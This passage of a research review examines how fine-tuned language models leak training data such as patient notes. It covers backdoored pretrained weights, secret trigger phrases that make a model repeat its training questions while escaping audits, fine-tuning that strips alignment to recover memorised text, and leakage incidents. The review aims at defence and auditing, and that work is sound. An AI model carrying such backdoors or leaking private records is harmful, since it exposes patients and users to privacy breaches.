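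*MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) extends the traps to federated learning, with an attacker who runs the central server. The attacker tampers with both the pretrained model and the LoRA matrices that the server sends out, and recovers training text from participants who use LoRA.

In *From Efficiency to Leakage*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to models that generate text, including a 3-billion-parameter Llama. They hid the traps in a small add-on layer and reserved one unit for each training example. With 2,000 such units and 800 examples, they reconstructed between 53% and 80% of the examples, depending on the model, the dataset and how the participant updated the weights. The model's accuracy hardly changed.

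With the most basic kind of update, the rebuilt text was nearly perfect. With AdamW, which developers normally use for language models, the text kept its general meaning but many words were replaced with similar ones, and one example misspelled the name of the singer it described. An attacker who rebuilt a patient's note this way might learn the medical history but get the name or phone number wrong. The attacker also needs data resembling the victim's, because the attack rebuilt fewer examples in most tests where the attacker prepared the traps with a different dataset.

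### Recovering private questions through queries alone

Most fine-tuned models are available only through a service that returns text. Zhang and colleagues showed that the publisher of a model can recover much of a customer's fine-tuning data even with this limited access.

These experiments target the users' messages in the training conversations. A model memorises those messages if the training loss includes them, as it does by default in some widely used training programs. A deployed chatbot writes only the replies, so an ordinary customer has no direct way to extract the memorised messages.

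Before release, the publisher trains the model to respond to a secret instruction by repeating a question from the publisher's own training data. The model learns a more general response, which is to write whatever it would predict when continuing a user's message. When the clinic fine-tunes the model, those predictions change to match the clinic's data, so the instruction now produces the clinic's questions. If those "questions" are patient notes and the replies are diagnoses, the attack targets the notes.

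Zhang and colleagues checked this explanation by comparing the probabilities for the next word of a reply to the secret instruction with those for the next word of a user's question. The difference between them, on a scale where 0 means identical, was 0.61 for an ordinary model and 0.11 for a tampered one.

The attacker also has to extract many different questions from the model, so the secret instruction includes the word each question should start with. The attacker needs to know little about the data, because the 50 most common opening words in public collections accounted for 88.5% of the questions in one of the victim's datasets and 96.4% in the other.

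The team tested four models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and the larger models leaked more. Each victim's dataset had 5,000 examples. In the best case, the attack recovered 76.3% of the questions word for word. When the attacker knew every opening word in the data, the figure for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model rose to 94.9%. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, one version of the attack recovered 39.6% of the questions, while the same instruction recovered 9.1% from a model without the backdoor.

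These rates are far higher than Furukawa and Oprea's best result from poisoning the training data, which was about 9%. The datasets and the rules for counting a match differed, but control over the starting model seems to be a large advantage.

There are reasons to expect a lower rate for the clinic. The victims' datasets contained general instructions and financial questions. A patient's note may be much longer than these, and the model has to get every token right to reproduce it exactly. The attack also produces many false questions. The true ones tend to recur more often, but recurrence doesn't prove that any particular note is real. The attacker also sampled 2,000 responses for each opening word, or as many as 100,000 for 50 words. A service that limits or monitors its customers' queries might notice that.

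Random secrets may be harder to obtain than ordinary sentences. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* that altered weights are poor at capturing rare, random strings such as access keys. They show that malicious code supplied with a model can make the model memorise these strings.

### What a careful user could notice

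The simplest check is whether the downloaded file matches the original developer's release. Wen and colleagues recommend that developers publish checksums, short codes calculated from a file that change if anyone alters the file. A checksum would reveal a tampered copy of a well-known model. It wouldn't help if a dishonest developer had put the backdoor in the official release, and it is little use for the many modified versions that have no trusted original.

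Testing the model's general ability is unlikely to reveal tampering. Zhang and colleagues' tampered models did as well as ordinary ones on a test of general knowledge and slightly better on a test of following instructions. Liu and colleagues' advanced start also made the fine-tuned models better at predicting new text, so a clinic comparing several downloads might prefer the tampered one. Data traps are more noticeable because they reduce accuracy. On the dataset with personal details, Rashid and colleagues' method raised perplexity after full fine-tuning from 9.15 to about 11. They describe the method's effect on quality as negligible, but a clinic with an ordinary model for comparison could have detected this increase.

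The clinic could also check whether a model has memorised its notes before fine-tuning. Wen and colleagues' tampered language models have already memorised the target records by then, so a model that can complete the clinic's unpublished notes before training on them should be treated as suspect. Nobody has shown how reliable this test would be, and it wouldn't detect the advanced start, because that attacker has never seen the clinic's notes. When Liu and colleagues ran a membership test on their tampered models before fine-tuning, the results were close to chance, as they were for the ordinary model.

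Other measures differed slightly between ordinary and tampered models, so Liu and colleagues made a less conspicuous version by restoring part of the original weights. This made the attack much less effective. With adapters, attacking the less conspicuous version identified fewer members at a 1% false-positive rate than attacking an ordinary model, for both the emails and the medical text.

A test after fine-tuning can also miss a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues considered a developer who suspects a hidden instruction and asks the fine-tuned model in plain words to repeat its training questions. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

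| Secret instruction built into the model | How the tester asks | Training questions recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | In plain words | 4.6% |
| A plainly worded request | In different plain words | 26.7% |
| A meaningless phrase | In plain words | 6.2% |
| A meaningless phrase | With the exact phrase | 35.9% |

If the secret instruction is a natural request, similar requests will partly trigger it, and the developer will see a suspiciously high extraction rate. If it is a meaningless phrase, the tampered model looks almost the same as an ordinary one. An extraction audit that finds little can therefore show that ordinary customers are unlikely to get the notes out, but the model's publisher may still be able to.

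Inspecting the weights directly is not yet a practical alternative. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) assumes that people who download a model can usually only send it inputs and observe its responses, since they have neither its training data nor the original weights to compare it with. File formats that prevent a model from running hidden code don't protect against the backdoor, because it is in the weights.

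The clinic has more control over how it trains and releases the model. Computing the loss only on the diagnoses should remove much of the basis for Zhang and colleagues' attack. Keeping the fine-tuned weights private blocks the main version of the data traps. LoRA weakened the attacks by Wen and colleagues and Rashid and colleagues, but Zhang and colleagues report that theirs still works with it. Returning fewer probabilities helps only partly. When the service showed only the five most likely tokens, Wen and colleagues' attack still identified 44.8% of members, about half as many as with full access.

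### Known cases outside the laboratory

No privacy backdoor in published weights appears to be publicly known as of December 2026. The known malicious models that attackers have published carry conventional malware. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. In the main campaign, attackers hid a program for controlling Windows computers at the end of the model files.

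Attackers also imitate popular models, and a privacy backdoor could reach a clinic this way. A Russian news report, *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026), describes fake copies of Qwen2 that mined cryptocurrency on their victims' computers. One of the most popular fakes contained no neural network. In November 2026, the security company JFrog found a supposed version of Llama 3.2 that contained a program for stealing passwords and keys, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Hugging Face disabled the uploader's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims.

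An attacker might also replace a genuine model by breaking into the platform that hosts it. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, mentions that AI agents hacked Hugging Face earlier in 2026, but doesn't report that they altered any weights. The same article shows how readily people share modified models, since in July the platform hosted more than 6,500 that were labelled as having had their safety restrictions removed.

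The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried a privacy backdoor. Security tools can recognise malware by its code, but a privacy backdoor may consist only of slightly different weights. The victim may also never find out, because the attacker's queries look like any other customer's. However, an attacker who can get malware onto the clinic's computers can copy the notes directly, which is easier and more reliable than any of these methods. A privacy backdoor is therefore worth using mainly against a clinic that blocks untrusted code and trains on an isolated computer, but still trusts the weights it has downloaded.

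## Experiments in which fine-tuning brings back data learned earlier

Fine-tuning can also expose people whose records aren't in the fine-tuning data. Suppose the clinic fine-tuned its model on last year's notes, tested it and failed to extract any patient's email address. If the clinic trains the model further on this year's notes, some of last year's addresses may become extractable, even though the new notes don't contain them. Text from pretraining can become extractable in the same way.

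Researchers have proposed three explanations:

- **Removed refusals.** The model could reproduce the old text all along, but its developer had trained it to converse and to decline such requests. Fine-tuning weakens that training.
- **Restored associations.** The model still holds traces of a person's name and address but no longer links them. Training on other people's names and addresses re-establishes the link.
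- **Overlapping text.** The new records share names or phrases with the old ones, so learning the new text also makes the old text more probable.

Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning makes the model better at guessing the old record without remembering it, for example by showing it how a company forms its email addresses. Several of the experiments cannot easily rule this out.

### Undoing a chatbot's training

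Developers turn a pretrained model into a chatbot through further training, often called alignment, which teaches it to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) explains why this makes memorised text harder to extract. The usual prefix test relies on the model continuing a text, but a chatbot treats the text as a message to answer, and even if it does continue, it may refuse to recite training data. The memorised text is still in the weights, and the researchers found a flaw that made ChatGPT stop behaving like a chatbot and output its pretraining data. Their web page, *extracting training data from chatgpt*, describes chat alignment as hiding memorisation.

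*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the later version of that work, describes two attacks that undid alignment and recovered thousands of training examples from ChatGPT and similar models. The attack that used OpenAI's fine-tuning service recovered the *New York Times* passages. Cooper, a co-author, notes that the team counted only matches of at least 50 tokens.

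The fine-tuning was meant to disable ChatGPT's alignment, so the natural explanation is that the model stopped refusing requests. The result doesn't show whether fine-tuning also strengthened the model's memory of the articles.

*Retracing the Past* (2025) proposes a method that relies even less on useful training data. It fine-tunes an aligned model on questions paired with wrong answers, without the usual chat format. These pairs can't teach the model which details belong to which person, but they are meant to disturb what it has learned.

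Removed refusals can't be the whole story, because fine-tuning has also brought back earlier data in GPT-2, which never had this kind of alignment.

### Recovering addresses from ten examples

OpenAI opened fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 to its customers in August 2023. *The Janus Interface* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2023) showed how an attacker might use such a service to recover personal details from a model's earlier training data. The attacker needs a few real pairs of names and email addresses from that data, perhaps from an earlier leak. They fine-tune the model to give the address when given the name, stop before it overfits those examples, and then ask for other people's addresses.

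With GPT-2 models, the attack recovered up to 35.19% of the targeted email addresses in the Enron data. It also recovered up to 6.16% of locations from a collection of European human-rights cases and 2.08% of social security numbers from a privacy dataset. With GPT-3.5, ten examples were enough to recover nearly 70% of the email addresses, for less than $20.

Chen and colleagues attribute this to restored associations between names and addresses. They compared GPT-2's internal representations of these, layer by layer, before and after the model had partly forgotten the data. The representations remained largely intact in most layers, and the main damage was in the last layer. Fine-tuning on a few name-address pairs partly rebuilt the last layer's representations for other pairs of the same type.

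However, email addresses are often guessable. One of the paper's examples is recovering "jsmith1@enron.com" for a person named John Smith. Ten real pairs may be enough to teach a model how Enron formed its addresses, and it could then get many others right without having memorised them. The lower success rates for locations and social security numbers fit this explanation, though those details also came from different datasets.

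The 2.08% may therefore be better evidence of memory than the 70%. Nobody can work out a social security number from a name, and a random guess at nine digits would almost never succeed. If the numbers in the dataset were random and unrepeated, the model must have stored most of the ones it got right.

Two other findings also suggest that memory played a part, but neither rules out guessing:

- **Real examples worked best.** Fine-tuning on pairs from the model's training data recovered more than fine-tuning on other pairs. But real addresses also teach the correct format, which invented ones may not.
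- **Fine-tuning beat examples in the prompt.** Putting known pairs in the prompt also shows the model the format, yet this recovered fewer details. But GPT-2 is poor at learning from a few examples in a prompt, and GPT-3.5 may have refused to answer.

A cleaner test would take a similar model that had not been trained on the Enron emails and fine-tune it on the same ten pairs. Any addresses that model got right would be guesses, so only GPT-3.5's excess over that number would count as recovered memory. The 70% for GPT-3.5 is hard to interpret without that comparison.

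### Addresses that become extractable later

An attacker designed the fine-tuning data in the Janus experiments, but Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) found in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* that ordinary training can have a similar effect.

They inserted Enron email addresses into Wikipedia passages, with each address appearing only once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the result. They saved a copy of the model after each tenth of the training. They then gave each copy 25,000 ten-token prompts of random web text and searched the outputs for addresses from the training data. An attacker using this method doesn't need to know anything about the people in the data. They also checked that the original model didn't produce any of the addresses when given the same prompts.

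Some addresses were extractable from the first copy of the model saved after it had seen them (immediate memorisation). Some of these stayed extractable, while others stopped being extractable and occasionally became extractable again. Other addresses became extractable only after the model had trained on different text. Borkar and colleagues call this assisted memorisation. It accounted for up to a third of cases and, late in training, was about three times as common as immediate memorisation. They saw similar trends in Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B.

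To test whether these addresses would eventually have become extractable whatever the model trained on next, the team went back to the point where the model first saw an address and continued training on fresh text. They did this seven times for each of four addresses. On average, an address became extractable in 35.7% of the trials, so the result depended on the later text, but no single set of passages was necessary.

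For each of 177 cases of assisted memorisation, the team then removed later passages that contained the names in the address and repeated that part of the training. Only 10 of the addresses could still be extracted. In the clinic's case, an address containing the name Maria Keller might become extractable after the model trains on notes about other people called Maria or Keller.

Removing the overlapping text probably didn't cause all of the 167 changes. In the test with fresh text, addresses failed to surface in almost two-thirds of the trials, even though the team hadn't deliberately removed any overlap. At that rate, about 63 of the 177 addresses would have surfaced again, but only 10 did. The comparison is rough because the fresh-text test covered only four addresses and changed all of the text. But the gap is large enough to suggest that overlap matters a lot.

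A simple statistical model supports this. It compared addresses with the same first name but different last names and predicted which would surface later. About 94% of the addresses it picked did surface, and it picked about 87% of all those that surfaced. Overlap with the later text was the most useful predictor.

Guessing may again explain part of the result. A model that has just been given text about someone called McCarthy may put that name into a common address format and happen to produce a real address. The check on the original model doesn't rule this out, because it was done before the model was trained on passages full of email addresses. A better check would count the real Enron addresses that the fine-tuned model produces but that were never in its training data. Testing with random codes instead of addresses would be better still, because the model couldn't guess them from overlapping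 names.

### Adding and removing other people's data

An organisation may also restart fine-tuning from the original model, for example when more patients agree to share their notes. Borkar and colleagues simulated this with ten training sets that contained from 10% to 100% of a pool of email addresses, in steps of 10%. Each set included all the addresses in the smaller ones. They fine-tuned a separate model on each set for three epochs and tested all ten with the same prompts.

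The model trained on half of the addresses revealed 57 of them, while the model trained on all of them revealed 283, about five times as many. These figures come from sampling, in which the model picks at random among likely tokens. When the model always chose the most likely token, the number revealed still rose substantially, but no faster than the number of addresses.

The people already in the data were also more exposed. The model trained on the full pool revealed up to about 7.5 times as many of the addresses in the smallest set as the model trained on that set alone. In 41 of the 45 comparisons between a smaller and a larger set, the larger set exposed more of the original addresses. The comparisons reuse the same ten models, so they are weaker evidence than 45 independent experiments.

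This resembles the effect of frequent codes on rare ones in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, but it may have a simpler cause. A model trained on more addresses probably writes more of them, which gives it more chances to produce each one. The cause matters for how the clinic should respond, because if the model is mostly guessing, the clinic can't protect an address by leaving it out of the training data.

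Removing some people's data can also expose other people's. Borkar and colleagues removed every address they had extracted, fine-tuned the original model again on the remaining data, and repeated the same prompts. The model produced new addresses, and only after four rounds did the prompts stop exposing more. Removing a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones.

Retraining on unchanged data can also produce slightly different results, so the team trained five more models without removing anything. In every comparison, the models trained after removals revealed more new addresses than these did. The newly exposed addresses were already nearly as predictable to the original model as the ones it revealed, which suggests that they were close to extractable from the start. If a patient asks the clinic to delete their notes, the clinic should therefore test the retrained model for other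 patients' details as well as that patient's.

### How much of a book comes back

The largest claims about recovering earlier data concern books. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 to turn plot summaries into prose. (A different Liu wrote *PreCurious*.) They fine-tuned the models on an author's books and tested them on books left out of that data. In 30 cases, the test book was by the same author. In another 51, the models were fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels, and the test books were by 32 other authors.

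The team split each test book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarise each excerpt in about half as many words. The fine-tuned models then wrote 100 versions of every excerpt from its summary. A word in the book counted as reproduced if it was in a run of at least five words that appeared in any of these outputs. By this measure, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books.

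Cooper argued in September 2026 that this measure is invalid. Part of the motive for writing was that people preparing copyright lawsuits wanted to cite it. A five-word match can easily occur by chance and is far shorter than the usual 50-token standard. The measure also pools matches from about 100 times as much text as the book contains. If a matching phrase occurs six times in the book, all six places count as covered.

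Cooper's other main objection is that the summaries may give away the wording. Suppose a book contains the words "Anna and Tom walked down to the harbour", and the summary mentions that Anna goes down to the old harbour with her brother Tom. A capable model could then write the original eight words without having seen the book. Liu and colleagues discount any run of five words that also appears in the prompt, but this wouldn't catch words the model has rearranged. The prompts for GPT-4o also included an instruction to use every sentence of the summary in order.

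Cooper accepts the long matches as genuine because nobody could reproduce hundreds of consecutive words from a summary. The table shows how much the two kinds of result can differ for GPT-4o after training on Murakami's writing.

| Book | Words covered | Longest match in one output | Matches of more than 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline* | 91.9% | 394 words | 249 |
| *The Hunger Games* | 79.2% | 467 words | 485 |
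| *The Client* | 47.2% | 20 words | 0 |
| *Human Acts* | 25.4% | 15 words | 0 |

GPT-4o has clearly memorised long passages of the first two books. Matches cover nearly half of *The Client*, but none is long enough to be good evidence of memorisation. Cooper found 24 such cases among the 243 book-model combinations, with coverage of 20% to 51% and no match longer than 20 words.

### What the November 2026 version adds

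The November 2026 version of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reports how long the matches are, which Cooper had criticised the paper for omitting. When the models had trained on Murakami and the test book was by another author, 76.6% of covered words came from matches of five to nine words. Matches of at least 50 words accounted for 5.6% of covered words, or roughly 2.7% of the books' text, since average coverage was 48.5%. When the training and test books were by the same author, these longer matches made up about 0.6% of the text.

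For a few famous books, however, matches of at least 50 words covered much of the text. With GPT-4o, they covered 68.9% of *Coraline* and 43.6% of both *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*. With Gemini, they covered 41.6% of *Sapiens*. The claim that a model can reproduce a large part of a book therefore holds for these books even by a strict standard.

The new version also estimates how much coverage arises by chance. Comparing two unrelated books directly gave an average of 0.9%, and comparing a book with the fine-tuned models' output for an unrelated book gave 11.1%. Coverage in the main experiments averaged 35.2% for books by the same author and 48.5% for books by other authors, so chance alone can't explain these results.

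The chance test doesn't answer the objection about the summaries, because the models were working from summaries of a different book, which couldn't reveal the wording of the one being checked. The control Cooper asked for would repeat the whole procedure on books published after the models were trained, so the models would have detailed summaries of the right book but no memory of it.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether more revealing summaries led to longer matches. On average, a summary contained 57% of the names in its excerpt and about 20% of the other important words. These and two other measures of overlap had almost no correlation with the length of each excerpt's longest match. This does little to answer Cooper's objection, because the objection concerns the short matches that make up most of the coverage.

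The chance test and the correlations don't replace a test on new books. The short matches probably include some memorised text, because coverage was higher for more popular books (a rank correlation of 0.70), and summaries should reveal about as much of an obscure book as of a famous one. Liu and colleagues also point out that the three models covered very similar parts of each book. That similarity is less convincing evidence of memorisation, because all three worked from the same summaries.

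### Why the books came back

The team also fine-tuned the models on the same task using machine-written stories. The table compares the results for Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. Cooper gives the figures for the machine-written stories.

| Model | Coverage after machine-written stories | Longest match | Coverage after Murakami | Longest match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.4% | 18 words | 72.3% | 425 words |
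| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.2% | 64 words | 70.8% | 326 words |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 20.3% | 90 words | 50.6% | 244 words |

Liu and colleagues call the gains from machine-written stories marginal, but GPT-4o's coverage was only 6.3% before fine-tuning. Cooper points out that 19.4% coverage can't count as almost nothing in this test and as a fifth of a book in the main results. The difference in long matches is harder to dispute. Training on Virginia Woolf's out-of-copyright novels worked about as well as training on Murakami's.

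The machine-written stories might have worked about as well if fine-tuning had only removed refusals. Overlapping text is also an unlikely explanation, since novels by Murakami and Woolf probably share few distinctive phrases with Atwood's. Llama 3.1 405B recovered parts of two French novels after fine-tuning on English text alone.

Liu and colleagues argue that the effect depends on whether the fine-tuning text was already in the pretraining data. They think training a model on familiar books restores its access to other books it has stored. Consistent with this, a summary of one passage often led a model to recite a different passage from the same book. Such cases made up 39.9% of GPT-4o's matches longer than 20 words, and the recited passages tended to resemble the summarised one.

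The writing style of the training text could also explain the difference. A model trained on machine-written stories learns to write like them, so it may depart from Atwood's wording even if it remembers the original. A fairer comparison would use recent novels of similar quality that the models had never seen.

Removing the effects of alignment probably still helps. Llama 3.1 405B is available both before and after its chat training. Coverage reached 92.0% before chat training and fell to between 10.5% and 24.5% afterwards, depending on the book. Fine-tuning on Murakami then raised it to between 49.7% and 80.3%. These figures use the disputed measure, but the drop and recovery are far larger than the 11.1% that arises by chance.

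Popular books are a poor guide to patient notes because a novel may appear many times in the pretraining data, in full or in quotations, whereas a note may appear once in a fine-tuning set. The method also requires the book's text to produce the summaries, and it is expensive. Cooper estimates that generating the GPT-4o outputs alone cost about $11,500 to $14,400, or roughly $140 to $180 per book. The experiments on email addresses are closer to the clinic's situation, although they used smaller models and details that are easier to guess.

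### What an audit of the latest data misses

A clinic that tests its model only for leaks of this year's notes could miss leaks of last year's. Borkar and colleagues recommend that audits cover all the data in a model's training history. The clinic would therefore keep the canaries and test prompts from each round of fine-tuning and run them again after every later round, because a good result from last year applies only to last year's model.

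The clinic should also test the exact version it plans to release. Addresses became extractable, stopped being so, and then became extractable again during a single training run, so testing an earlier or later version may give a different result.

For each group of real details it tests, the clinic needs a comparison group of similar details that the model has never seen. Otherwise, it may mistake the model's better guessing for recovered memory. Canaries with random numbers largely avoid this problem, but they don't measure the effect of overlapping names. To test that, the clinic could pair realistic names with random codes in some canaries and check whether training on records of other people with the same names makes the codes easier to extract.

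If the clinic fine-tunes the original downloaded model each year, instead of continuing to train last year's, it removes the risk from old notes that are no longer in the training set. If it combines the old notes with the new ones, the larger dataset may still expose more of the earlier patients. In either case, text from pretraining can also resurface, and comparing the model's outputs before and after fine-tuning is only a partial check for this.

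If customers can fine-tune the clinic's model, testing how it responds to ordinary questions isn't enough. A model that refuses to reveal a patient's address may reveal it after a customer fine-tunes it on a few examples. The audit should include a copy that the clinic has fine-tuned as an attacker might, and check it for details from every earlier stage of training.

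## Evidence from deployed systems and real sensitive data

Nearly all of the evidence so far comes from models that researchers trained or fine-tuned themselves, and much less comes from models that companies and hospitals run. The attacks on ChatGPT recovered text from its pretraining data, not private records from fine-tuning. Regulators in Canada and South Korea have investigated companies that trained chatbots on private conversations, but neither investigation established that a deployed model had reproduced someone's private record from its weights. Research on real patients' records is closer to the clinic's situation, but the researchers attacked their own models or openly published ones rather than a system in use at a hospital.

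### Which patients are most exposed

The membership attack that Knolle and colleagues ran on real medical data worked almost every time on some patients, despite its poor average. To find those patients, they gave each record its own AUC. They collected each model's confidence in the right answer, then compared the models trained on the record with those trained without it:

$$\text{AUC}(x) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{in}} - \mu_{\text{out}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{in}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{out}}^2}}\right).$$

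Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the confidence on a log-odds scale, and $\Phi$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. A patient with several records gets the score of their most exposed record, because recognising even one X-ray shows that the patient was in the dataset.

The paper calls a score of 0.95 or more near-perfect, which is a little generous. If the two groups of models have equal spreads, a score of exactly 0.95 means their averages are about 2.3 standard deviations apart. An attacker who accepts a false-positive rate of 1% would then identify the patient half of the time, or about 22% of the time at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Patients whose scores are closer to 1 have much less protection.

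The team tuned the models for accuracy on new patients and kept the version of each that generalised best, so careless training doesn't explain these results.

The team then compared each patient group's share of the most exposed 1% of records with its share of the whole dataset.

| Dataset | Group | Share of the most exposed records, relative to share of the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency department | Patients with cancer | 1.2 times |
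| Emergency department | Black patients | 1.3 times |
| Emergency department | Patients with Medicaid, US public insurance for people on low incomes | 2.3 times |
| Mammograms | Benign findings | 1.6 times |
| Mammograms | Almost entirely fatty breasts | 1.9 times |
| Mammograms | Extremely dense breasts | 8.6 times |
| Mammograms | Findings that suggest cancer | 12.8 times |

The mammogram models predicted only breast density, and their training labels did not cover tumours. Images with suspicious findings were still over-represented, probably because most of the women in the dataset had healthy breasts. This fits the long-tail argument, but a group's size correlated only weakly to moderately with its over-representation, so size explains only part of the pattern.

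These ratios don't give the risk to a typical member of each group. Most Medicaid patients could be hardly exposed, even though Medicaid patients make up an unusually large share of the top 1%. A bigger concern for the clinic is that an unusual diagnosis can make a patient easier to identify and also give them more to lose if they are identified.

### An attack on two published models

Because training 200 models to attack one clinic would be a lot of work, Knolle and colleagues also tried a much less demanding attack on two chest X-ray models that anyone can download. The attacker had no access to the training data and used a third published model, trained on a different set of X-rays, for comparison. The attack runs on an ordinary computer without a graphics processor.

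Its AUC was 0.61 against one model and 0.65 against the other. Differences between hospitals may account for part of this performance, because each model's members came from one hospital and the non-members from another. A model could be more confident about its own hospital's images without having memorised any of them. The team acknowledges the figures aren't comparable with those from standard tests, but argues that a real attacker would face a similar mixture of sources. The result shows the attack is practical, but not how many patients an attacker could identify with it.

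### Why an earlier clinical study found so little

Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, mostly failed to get patient information out of a language model. They took BERT, which predicts missing words, and trained it further on about 1.2 million real notes from a US hospital database. Placeholders had replaced the patients' names in the database, so the team filled them with invented names. They then gave the model a patient's name, from a set of 27,906, and used it to rank the conditions the patient might have.

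The model's ranking had an AUC of 0.614 for diagnosis codes, which is better than chance, but ranking the conditions by how common they were, without using the name, gave 0.926. The team also trained a separate classifier on the model's internal representations. It scored 0.917 with both the name and the condition and 0.932 with only the condition, because it had learned which conditions were common rather than who had them.

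Lehman and colleagues also generated text from the models, with inconclusive results. When a generated sentence contained both a patient's name and a condition, the patient had that condition 23.5% of the time, compared with 12.2% for an ordinary BERT not trained on the notes. The difference could come from memorised records, or the model may just have learned which conditions the hospital's patients tend to have.

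The results differ from those of Knolle and colleagues largely because the attackers have different tasks. Their attacker already has the record, whereas the attacker in the BERT experiments has only a name and wants the diagnosis, which requires the model to have linked the two. The model had few chances to learn that link, because only 0.3% of the sentences contained a patient's last name.

The rarity of names can't be the whole explanation, though, because the AUC hardly changed, at 0.616, when the team added the patient's name to every sentence before training. BERT is also poor at generating text, and the team tried mostly simple methods. They averaged their scores over all patients, which could hide a few who were badly exposed.

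This kind of extraction is still not easy with newer models that do write text, as the small number of correct names in the German hospital experiments shows. But Lehman and colleagues advised researchers to release only models trained on fully de-identified notes.

### The conversations that OpenAI used for fine-tuning

In May 2026, four Canadian privacy regulators published the results of a three-year investigation into ChatGPT. Their report, *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta, 2026), describes how OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 partly on users' conversations. OpenAI used only some of the conversations, separated them from users' accounts, ran a filter to remove certain identifiers, and told its reviewers to exclude anything that might be personal.

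The filter left in opinions and descriptions of people, which can reveal someone's health, ethnicity or sexual orientation. A clinic that removes every name and phone number from its notes may still train a model on text that a patient's relatives would recognise.

The regulators accepted that fine-tuning on conversations was proportionate, given these precautions. But three of the four found that OpenAI should have obtained users' express consent, because the conversations could contain sensitive information and people didn't expect this use of them. Quebec's regulator found that the setting allowing training on conversations should have been off by default. Until April 2024, anyone who turned it off in their account settings also lost their chat history.

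The investigation produced much less evidence about leakage. OpenAI refused to let the regulators examine its systems, citing security, confidentiality and operational reasons. The regulators did test ChatGPT as ordinary users, but the tests they describe covered things such as account creation, accuracy warnings and data exports, and they report no attempt to extract other people's conversations.

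OpenAI told the regulators that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were 98% and 100% effective at keeping private or sensitive information out of their answers, but gave no evidence for this. It had no measure of how often the models revealed opinions or rumours about people. Even if accurate, the figures would show only how well the models withhold information, not how much they have memorised.

OpenAI also argued that personal information in ChatGPT's answers would most likely be widely available on the internet. This argument is plausible for pretraining data but less reassuring for fine-tuning data, where a record can leak even if it appears only once.

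The company has since replaced the filter with its own tool for masking personal details. On a public set of synthetic examples, the tool found 98% to 99% of these details after some training on examples from the same set. At 99%, a dataset with a million personal details would still contain 10,000 after masking, and the tool may find a smaller share in real conversations.

### A chatbot that leaked from a database

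In early 2021, a South Korean chatbot called Iruda, or Lee Luda, gave out people's names, addresses and bank account numbers, as Kim (2021) reported in *The Korea Times*. Its developer, ScatterLab, had collected private messages through apps that offered dating advice. The chatbot's design suggests a simpler explanation for the disclosures than a model reciting its training data.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* summarises a decision made that April by the country's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC). ScatterLab trained its model on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 people without removing names, phone numbers or addresses. It also put 100 million messages from women in their twenties into a database of possible replies. Iruda answered users by selecting one of these messages and sending it. Asia Economy's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million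 Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* describes the same design.

The chatbot only selected stored messages and couldn't write out an address from its weights, so the private details almost certainly came from the database. This is an inference from the design, because the published accounts don't trace individual leaks to their source. The model may also have memorised some messages, but the chatbot had no way to reveal what the model had memorised.

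According to *개인정보보호위원회의 ‘이루다’ 제재처분에 비추어 본 비정형 데이터 활용에 관한 법적 쟁점* (2021), an analysis by the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, the commission ruled that agreeing to "new service development" was not valid consent for ScatterLab to use private messages for a chatbot. It also ruled that ScatterLab had broken the law by sharing the messages in the reply database without disguising people's identities. It fined the company 103.3 million won, about $93,000.

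In another of the violations, ScatterLab published 1,431 of the messages themselves, along with models, on the code-sharing site GitHub. The messages contained 22 first names and 34 locations.

In Koo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*, a ScatterLab official promises to discard both the database and the model, although removing the database alone would have stopped these replies. If the clinic's chatbot looks up patient notes while answering and reveals one, the clinic can check whether the model memorised it by disconnecting the database and repeating the prompt several times. A long, exact passage that still appears must come from the weights, but a common name could be a guess.

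### Why outsiders can rarely confirm a leak

Someone who receives a stranger's phone number from a chatbot usually can't tell where it came from. To trace it, an investigator needs the fine-tuning data and a comparison model trained without the number, and must know whether the chatbot could search a database or the internet. Researchers who train their own models have all of this. The Canadian regulators had legal powers and worked for three years, but did not get to examine OpenAI's systems.

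The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence of how often models leak. A person whose diagnosis appears in someone else's conversation will probably never hear about it, and the user who sees it may assume that the model made it up.

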